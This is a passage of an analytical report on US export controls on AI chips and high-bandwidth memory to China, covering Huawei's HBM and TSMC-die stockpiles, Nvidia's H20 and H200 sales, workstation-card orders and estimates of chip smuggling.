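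Advanced packaging assembles processor dies and memory, and a failure at this stage can waste both good dies and good memory. Industry sources quoted in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) said that only about 75% of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips survived packaging.

The Ascend 910B has one logic die and 64 gigabytes of HBM, and the 910C has two of those dies and 128 gigabytes. If each stack holds 16 gigabytes, both models need four stacks per die. A company that had a million dies and a million stacks could therefore use only 250,000 of the dies, and buying more dies wouldn't help. Huawei probably had a similar mismatch of parts after 2020, when it wrote down parts it could no longer use.

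### Five months to buy memory

On 31 July 2024, Bloomberg's *U.S. Weighs Restrictions on China's Access To AI Memory Chips* reported that the US government was considering an export control on HBM and might announce it as early as late August. The control would cover HBM2, first sold in 2016, and all newer types.

Chinese companies had already begun to stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024), in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, reported on 6 August that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more of it since early 2024. One of their sources said China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, two generations behind the most advanced version.

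Of the three companies that made HBM in quantity, only Samsung had some to sell to China. Micron had stopped selling it there in 2023, and SK Hynix had sold all its output for 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung had failed to win much business from Western accelerator makers. Samsung therefore had a strong reason to sell to Chinese buyers.

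The rule came on 2 December, four months after the leak. The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. As with performance density for processors, measuring relative to area stops buyers from switching to smaller stacks. All HBM then in production exceeded the limit, including HBM2E. (Patel and colleagues describe the control as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, which would have exempted most of what China was buying.)

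Exporters did not have to comply with the HBM control until 31 December. BIS said it had set later compliance dates where national security allowed, to give companies time to classify their goods and prepare. BIS required compliance with other parts of the rule on the day of release, so it could have done the same for HBM.

### How much HBM China bought

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. At $15 per gigabyte, a price Epoch assumes for smuggled memory, 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes would cost about $3.1 billion.

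CSIS gives no count, but its industry sources said Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of planned production. Epoch AI starts from the same total as SemiAnalysis, about 13 million stacks, and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Epoch also draws on SemiAnalysis's work elsewhere, so its figure is probably not an independent check.

The 7 million stacks shipped in December are the most surprising part of the estimate, because memory takes months to make. Samsung could have shipped that many in one month only from stock or from production it had already started. Patel and colleagues also describe the rush as lasting a whole quarter, so the one-month figure is less certain than the total.

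If the figure is right, more than half of the memory left for China after BIS had published the rule. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 650,000 after packaging losses. CSIS blames the leak, and compares the policy to a surprise attack that went ahead after the surprise was lost. But Chinese firms had been stockpiling for months before Bloomberg's story, and the delay between publication and the compliance date may have let in more memory than the leak did. The leak also added to the effect of the delay, because Samsung could prepare stock for a final rush once it knew a control was likely. An immediate compliance date would probably have stopped much of the December trade, though Samsung might have shipped some of it in November instead.

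HBM did not need a licence for China until the end of December, so Chinese companies could generally buy it lawfully. The legality of Huawei's share is harder to judge because the August 2020 rule still required a licence for many foreign-made chips if Huawei was involved in the sale. CSIS describes Huawei's purchases as legal but says they may have gone through shell companies. Patel and colleagues say Samsung's Chinese customers passed memory on to Huawei. Samsung's sales could therefore have been lawful even if a later transfer to Huawei was not.

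Some HBM also reached China after the deadline. The new control covered memory shipped by itself, while memory already packaged with a processor fell under the rules for the finished chip. According to Patel and colleagues, two distributors used this gap to send China non-functional chips with HBM attached. Epoch estimated the quantity by treating unusual jumps in the distributors' revenue as sales of smuggled memory, but it calls the result highly speculative.

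### The dies TSMC made

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a 910B die that TSMC had made, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TSMC had halted shipments to a customer that month after its chips turned up at Huawei, a Taiwanese official said in AFP's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). The Korea Times (2024) reported that TSMC also notified the US and Taiwanese authorities.

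The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered chips matching the one in Huawei's product, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* (2024). Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but Epoch describes it as a shell company through which Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers.

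Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. Epoch's spending figure is consistent with either estimate. With that money, Huawei could have bought 50,000 wafers at about $10,000 each. About 80 dies of this size (665 square millimetres) fit on a wafer, so 50,000 wafers would hold about 4 million. Half would have to work to yield 2 million good dies, and nearly three-quarters to yield 2.9 million, and both rates are plausible for such a large die.

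Whatever the exact number, Huawei obtained these dies despite a rule BIS wrote to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Huawei couldn't have ordered them under its own name, the way Chinese firms could order memory from Samsung. TSMC's liability depends partly on what it knew, or had reason to know, about the customer.

In November 2024 BIS reportedly sent TSMC an "is informed" letter that stopped it from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers without a licence. In 2025 the US government was assessing a $1 billion fine against TSMC, according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The fine would be about twice what Huawei is thought to have paid for the wafers.

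### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry may not know exactly what a customer's chip will do, and its contract may forbid it from analysing the design files. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance limits. A customer could also order a bare die and have another company add the memory later, so the foundry never saw the finished accelerator.

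In January 2025, BIS stopped relying on the customer's word. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it uses a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced. This covers a huge range of products, including phone processors, so the rule offers three ways to overcome the presumption:

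- **A trusted designer.** BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain partner countries could also qualify if they had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip outside China and other restricted countries and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
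- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 listed packaging companies confirms the same limit.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit per square millimetre. At about 90 million per square millimetre, typical of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, Huawei's die would have about 60 billion transistors, twice the basic limit. A Chinese phone company can still have TSMC make a chip with 20 billion transistors if TSMC or an approved company packages it.

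The rule took effect on 16 January, and companies had to comply by 31 January. Fifteen days was not enough time to make new chips, so buyers had little chance to stockpile. Goods already on their way could arrive until 3 March. BIS also put Sophgo on the Entity List in January.

CSIS thought the rule would probably end Huawei's access to TSMC for AI chips, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order chips on Huawei's behalf. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues said they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to buy other chips from TSMC, including networking switches. Such purchases would leave SMIC with more capacity for AI processors. BIS tightened its rules for foundries again in 2026.

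### Which part runs out first

The table shows how many Ascend 910Cs each stock could supply if Huawei had enough of every other part. The last column applies the 25% packaging loss that CSIS reported.

| Stock | Quantity | 910Cs before losses | 910Cs after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, CSIS estimate | 2 million | 1.00 million | 0.75 million |
| TSMC dies, SemiAnalysis estimate | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |
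| HBM, Huawei's assumed 80% share | 10.4 million stacks | 1.30 million | 0.98 million |
| HBM, all of China's stock | 13 million stacks | 1.63 million | 1.22 million |

On these figures, Huawei could make about 750,000 to 1.1 million finished 910Cs from the foreign dies and memory. If TSMC made only 2 million dies, Huawei would run out of dies first and have about 2.4 million memory stacks left over. If TSMC made 2.9 million dies and Huawei got 80% of the HBM, the memory would run out first, leaving 300,000 dies unused.

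Huawei could replace the dies more easily than the memory, however. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to make the dies in large numbers, but they expected China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Memory was therefore the tighter limit, even if the TSMC dies ran out sooner. Chinese negotiators seem to have reached the same conclusion. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked the United States to relax its HBM controls during trade talks in 2025 but did not ask for more access to TSMC.

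### What Huawei produced in 2025 and 2026

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch later estimated that Huawei produced 800,000 in 2025. At least some of these chips contained stockpiled foreign parts. In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies and older HBM in several 910Cs, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

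Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch instead estimates 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, with memory from the following sources.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM bought before the control | 280,000 |
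| Ascend 910C | HBM smuggled in 2025 | 150,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The two forecasts nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM could support. They differ mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, which matters less when an AI model is processing a user's request than when it is generating the answer. Huawei uses the 950PR for the first task and saves its HBM for chips that do the second. The 950PR therefore partly makes up for the HBM that Huawei could no longer buy freely, but it is a less versatile chip.

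The HBM stock also seems to have lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. Epoch estimates that Huawei used about 7.6 million of the original 10.4 million stacks in late 2024 and 2025, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs if 80% survive packaging. This assumes Huawei received 80% of China's HBM stock. If it received 70%, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000.

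Epoch's figures imply that in 2026, two years after the control, about a quarter of the computing power of Huawei's new Ascend chips will come from chips built with memory bought before the control. But Epoch estimates that Huawei's total output that year will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

Epoch expects Huawei to use up the old stock in 2026, after which its output will depend much more on CXMT. Early buying may weaken the control here too. CXMT expected BIS to put it on the Entity List in December 2024 and bought years' worth of chipmaking machines beforehand, according to Patel and colleagues. BIS then left it off the list. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

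## Nvidia's chips for China: the H20 rush of 2025 and the H200 in 2026

Chinese internet companies generally preferred Nvidia's processors to Huawei's, partly because they had written much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In early 2025 they expected to lose access to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and they ordered far more H20s than Nvidia could deliver in time. Buyers in other countries faced a separate control that winter, with a published compliance date.

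### The AI Diffusion Rule's 120 days

On 13 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. The rule took effect on publication two days later, but exporters had 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

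Companies in mainland China had little reason to hurry, because they already needed licences for these chips. The 120 days mattered more to data-centre companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, which could still buy the chips without a licence.

Nvidia's accounts contain little evidence that such companies rushed. Its data-centre revenue rose by 10% in the quarter from late January to late April 2025, which fell entirely within the 120 days, but its sales had already been growing quickly. If Nvidia was already selling all it could make, a rush would have changed who received the chips without raising the total. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue by billing address rose from 11.2% to 18% in the financial year ending on 26 January, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia report, but almost all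 of that year came before the rule. Many customers also used Singapore only for invoicing, and goods shipped there made up less than 2% of revenue.

Any company that did hurry gained nothing by it. Companies in Singapore could keep buying without a licence for another 18 months, until BIS formally repealed and replaced the rule in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

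### What the H20 offered

Nvidia launched the H20 in the first half of 2024 to fit under the limits that had ended sales of the A800 and H800. The H100 is up to 6.69 times faster than the H20 at AI calculations, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. That ratio implies a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 for the H20, below the 2,400 at which the October 2023 restrictions began for a die of its size.

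Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed but gave it fast memory, which transfers about 4 terabytes of data per second. The H20 was therefore poor value for training large models but good for running them, because a model spends much of its time fetching data from memory when it generates an answer. The chip cost $10,000 to $12,000, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*.

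Demand for that kind of work jumped in early 2025, when DeepSeek's models became popular. In February Tencent began adding DeepSeek to WeChat, its messaging app.

### How many H20s Chinese companies ordered

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had started preparing in 2024 for a ban, KrASIA reported. They asked Nvidia to deliver about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Information reported at least $16 billion of H20 orders in the first three months of 2025.

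The two reports are compatible. Both figures are minimums, and the larger one covers Chinese companies "including" the three, so it may contain orders from others. At $12,000 a chip, $16 billion would buy about 1.33 million H20s, so orders from other companies for about 330,000 chips would explain the whole difference.

Nvidia's results fit the larger total. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion between late January and 9 April, when the US government stopped unlicensed shipments. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8.0 billion in the next. These figures add up to $15.1 billion, but the sum isn't a count of orders, because customers may have ordered some of the delivered chips in 2024 and the $8.0 billion is a forecast. Still, Nvidia evidently planned to deliver about $15 billion of H20s in six months, compared with sales of $17 billion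 for all its products in China in the whole previous financial year.

The $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia delivered amounted to 380,000 to 460,000 chips, at most 29% of the $16 billion that companies had ordered. Nvidia sold about $64 million of H20s a day before 9 April and had planned to ship about $130 million a day for the rest of the month, although companies often ship more at the end of a quarter.

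A Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that every major company in the industry had been stockpiling H20s, and the request for a year's supply by May supports that. But a company whose use of AI was growing as fast as Tencent's could have used up a "year's supply" in much less than a year, so companies would probably have placed some of the orders even without the threat of a ban.

### No notice in April, and a $4.5 billion charge

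On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, chip-to-chip bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

The government had cut the notice period for the A800 to six days in 2023, and this time it gave none. Nvidia complained to investors in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that it had no grace period to sell its remaining stock. Chinese companies had expected the ban for months and had already taken several billion dollars' worth of chips. A supplier who met ByteDance and Alibaba after the ban told Nikkei Asia that they were "very calm".

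Nvidia bore much of the cost. It first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). The final charge of $4.5 billion covered chips and components that Nvidia had made or agreed to buy for orders received before 9 April, which it could no longer fill. Separately, Nvidia lost about $10.5 billion in revenue over two quarters.

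In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that the H20 had no market outside China. In the following quarter, however, one customer outside China bought about $650 million of H20s, which let the company reverse $180 million of the charge, as Nvidia (2025) reported in August.

### Permission returned, but sales did not

In July 2025 the US government said it would allow H20 sales again. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, objected that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. He proposed replacing fixed limits with one that stayed just ahead of China's best chips. Such a limit would rise as those chips improved, so buyers could expect to buy something better later and would have less reason to hoard.

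The US government began reviewing licences in late July and granted some within weeks. By 27 August Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that US officials expected 15% of the revenue but had not published a regulation to collect it. Nvidia still thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased, according to AlphaStreet. In November, Nvidia told investors it had sold about $50 million worth.

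| Nvidia's quarter | H20 sales | What Nvidia had expected |
|---|---|---|
| Late January to late April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.1 billion without the April requirement |
| Late April to late July 2025 | None to China; $650 million elsewhere | $8.0 billion without the April requirement |
| Late July to late October 2025 | About $50 million | $2 billion to $5 billion if political problems eased |

By then the Chinese government had come to oppose the purchases and had issued guidance against the H20. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The Financial Times reported the instruction, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

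The companies that rushed to order H20s in early 2025 chose well, because a buyer who waited, correctly guessing that Washington would soon ease the restrictions, would have received almost no chips.

### The H200 rule and its limit on quantity

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February, according to *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

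The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official when it took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test a sample from every shipment. The government collected its 25% through a tariff on chips entering the country, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

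BIS also limited the quantity. For each chip model, let U be the total computing power shipped to customers for use in the United States, from the model's launch to the date of the licence application. Let C be the total exported to China and Macau. The exporter must show that

C ≤ 0.5 × U.

A control that starts on a given date doesn't limit how much buyers can order before then. If a ban begins on 30 June, a company with enough cash can take several years' supply in June, provided the seller has the chips. The January 2026 rule caps total H200 sales to Chinese companies at half the number Nvidia has shipped to American customers, so the cap rises only when Americans buy more. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American customers, Chinese companies can have 500,000 in total, no matter how many they order or how quickly.

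Exporters must also show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. Chinese buyers therefore cannot outbid American customers during a rush. Nvidia also cannot get a new allowance by designing a chip for China, because the rule covers only models already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

Some hoarding is still possible. The ceiling is based on American shipments since the chip's launch, so a large allowance was available as soon as the rule took effect, and buyers who feared another policy change had good reason to claim it quickly. Each model has its own ceiling, so buying AMD's MI325X doesn't use up the allowance for the H200. Buyers share each model's ceiling and compete for the same chips, which encourages them to ask for more than they need.

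Requests exceeded both Nvidia's stock and what the US government would approve. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each when Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures in Forkast (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to licensing data released by a House committee and reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Under the ceiling, approving all 3.4 million would have required American shipments of at least 6.8 million chips of the same models. The published data don't show how many applications BIS cut because of the ceiling and how many it refused for other reasons.

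### Beijing tells companies to stop ordering

In early January 2026, a week before BIS issued its rule, Beijing asked some Chinese technology companies to halt H200 orders. The government was still deciding whether to admit the chips and on what conditions. It made the request partly to discourage companies from rushing to stockpile before the decision, according to a report by The Information cited in RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*.

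A pending import decision gives buyers time to stock up, just as a pending export control does. Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted more than 200,000 H200s, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on SoylentNews. Stocks of that size would have reduced demand for Chinese chips, which Beijing wanted its companies to buy. Beijing could stop the rush by asking a few large companies to wait, whereas BIS has no such influence over Chinese buyers and has to act through the sellers.

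Beijing agreed in January to let in several hundred thousand H200s, but Nvidia had still sold none to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March Beijing reportedly gave full approval, and Nvidia restarted H200 production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026).

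By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the companies pulled back after new guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* describes Chinese fears that the chips could contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through American territory. The South China Morning Post reported that in July the head of BIS told Congress Nvidia had shipped "very few".

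The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when Tencent and ByteDance received 10,000 H200s each. Reports differ on where the companies could use them. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) says the chips were in Hong Kong and barred from the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says China granted import licences case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

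### Where H200 sales stand

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, after telling investors in August that it had assumed no such revenue in its forecast. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping the chips and had left them out of its next forecast. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

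Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. At $27,000 each, it would buy at most about 89,000 H200s.

That is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports. They would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales. Very few had shipped before July, so earlier sales can't explain the difference. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

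Demand for the H200 in China was strong. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 there, about three times the price a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Eight H200s bought from Nvidia at $27,000 each would have cost $216,000.

### Orders for millions of workstation cards

With the H200 largely out of reach, Chinese companies turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker product that they could import without a US licence. Nvidia unveiled this graphics card for professional desktop computers in September 2026. Its memory bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the limit of 1,400 that the US government set in April 2025. It lacks NVLink, so it is harder to use in large groups.

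The reported orders are enormous and grew within weeks. The October figures come from a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* relays Bloomberg's November figures, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* relays The Information's December figures.

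| Report in 2026 | Chinese orders | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| October | Over 6 million cards, including over 3 million for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | At most 3 million made worldwide in 2027 |
| November | About $70 billion, or 6.4 million cards at $11,000 each | 700,000 delivered by the end of 2027 |
| Early December | Over 10 million cards | 6 million made over one to two years |

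The supply figures can be partly reconciled. Six million cards over two years is 3 million a year, and Nvidia also has customers outside China. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they requested. That would be 300,000 to 600,000 of the 6 million, fairly close to Bloomberg's 700,000. The 1% in Stockton's headline refers only to the next few months.

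Rationing of this kind makes orders an unreliable measure of demand. A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to get 10% of its order will order a million. If every buyer had done this, orders for 6 million cards would represent a need for only 600,000. Some buyers may also have placed the same order with several server makers, intending to keep whichever arrived first. Inflating an order costs little unless the seller demands a deposit, and none of these reports shows that the buyers paid one. Stockton writes that Chinese firms had "spent" $35 billion, but Reuters described that sum as the sticker price of the orders.

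China also has real demand for the chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026. China's total supply of AI chips that year was at most 3.5 million, while demand was well over 5 million and could more than double in 2027. A shortage that large could absorb several million cards, especially weak ones. One B300 has almost six times the memory bandwidth of an RTX Pro 5500, so by that measure 6 million cards are equivalent to only about a million B300s.

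How much of this demand lasts depends on what else buyers can get. The RTX Pro 6000D, which performs about as well as the RTX Pro 5500, sold poorly in September 2025 at around $7,000. Buyers thought it expensive because a faster gaming card cost less than half as much on the grey market. A year later they were ordering the RTX Pro 5500 by the million at $11,400. Many of those orders would probably disappear if Beijing released the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, since 600,000 H200s would supply as much memory bandwidth as about 2 million RTX Pro 5500s.

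The increase from 6 million to 10 million cards is especially hard to interpret. It followed news that Nvidia would fill only a small part of each order, which encourages buyers to order more than they need. It also followed the US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power, which gave Chinese companies a real reason to want more chips at home. Chinese demand probably exceeds the 700,000 cards that Bloomberg expected Nvidia to deliver by the end of 2027, because companies were already buying more similar cards than that in a year. The case for 10 million is much weaker, because at $11,000 each they would cost $110 billion, more than six times Nvidia's total sales in China in the year before the H20 ban.

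Nvidia was developing a server rack to hold 256 of the cards but has paused the project until the US and Chinese governments give further guidance. Beijing may still refuse to let companies buy the cards in bulk, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D.

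## Smuggling and resale of controlled chips, from the Cold War to 2026

A Chinese company that missed a buying window, or has used up what it bought, can still try to obtain controlled chips illegally. Western governments faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when they tried to keep advanced computers out of the Soviet bloc.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. Its computer controls resembled today's chip controls. CoCom restricted machines above certain technical limits, including one on "processing data rate", a precursor of TPP, and raised the limits as faster computers became common.

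In November 1983 West German customs officers in Hamburg seized parts of a VAX 11/782, a powerful American computer, from a ship bound for Sweden. Swedish officers seized more of the equipment soon afterwards. The US government had licensed the sale to a company in South Africa, but American officials concluded that the real customer was the Soviet Union.

The CIA concluded in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) that lawful purchases, diversion and espionage had together roughly halved the Soviet lag in microelectronics since the mid-1970s, although the Soviet Union was still years behind. A few machines could make a difference because Soviet engineers wanted to study and copy them. A company training a large AI model needs thousands of working processors, so the number that smugglers deliver matters much more today.

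### How many AI chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed early on that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China in 2023, or possibly the low thousands. It warned that larger operations would follow (CNAS, 2023).

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS based its model on the sizes of reported cases. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers those claims unreliable.

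The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It measures computing power in "H100 equivalents" because by 2025 smugglers were also moving chips that were more than twice as fast as the H100. The table compares its results with those of CNAS and of an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range, H100 equivalents |
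|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch estimates the total in two ways and blends the results. One method starts from court cases and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100 equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of this. Epoch discounts the allegations because some may be false or exaggerated, then scales up the figure to allow for undetected smuggling.

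A simplified version of Epoch's calculation shows how much the total depends on the assumed detection rate. Suppose three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China. Adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100 equivalents, and subtracting 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect 10% of all smuggling, the true total is about 1.5 million. If they detect 25%, it is about 610,000, and if they detect 80%, it is about 190,000. Epoch's median for this method is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

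Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch's median estimate of 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from chip smuggling.

The other method counts sellers inside China. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through these vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. The full model gives a higher figure because a few very large vendors can greatly increase the total.

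The estimates in the table agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took its assumptions about vendors from CNAS.

Customs records provide a separate check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference is enough to buy roughly 100,000 chips at the prices in Epoch's case list. Some of it may not come from smuggling, because customs agencies don't always attribute goods to the same country. But a gap this large makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

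Smugglers seem to have supplied more computing power than Nvidia's lawful sales of the H20. Epoch puts those sales at almost $18 billion up to the April 2025 ban, which bought about 220,000 H100 equivalents. Its median for smuggling is three times as high. (The comparison uses calculating speed, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running finished models.)

### Old stock and smuggled stock look alike

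A controlled chip on sale in China may have been imported legally. Chinese companies could lawfully import the A100 until August 2022 and the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Epoch AI points out that selling such chips inside China may need a US licence but does not break Chinese law. An outsider who sees an A100 in a Shenzhen shop therefore can't tell whether it arrived before or after the ban.

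An H100 found in China is better evidence of smuggling. The US government imposed the licence requirement before Nvidia launched the chip, so China never had a large lawful stock of it. The same was true of the H200 until Nvidia began delivering licensed ones in August 2026. Since then, investigators have needed serial numbers or sales records to tell lawful H200s from smuggled ones.

A large stockpile is useful to smugglers as well as to its owner, because the more legal chips of a given model there are in a country, the less an inspector can infer about smuggling from finding one.

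### The totals reported in November 2026

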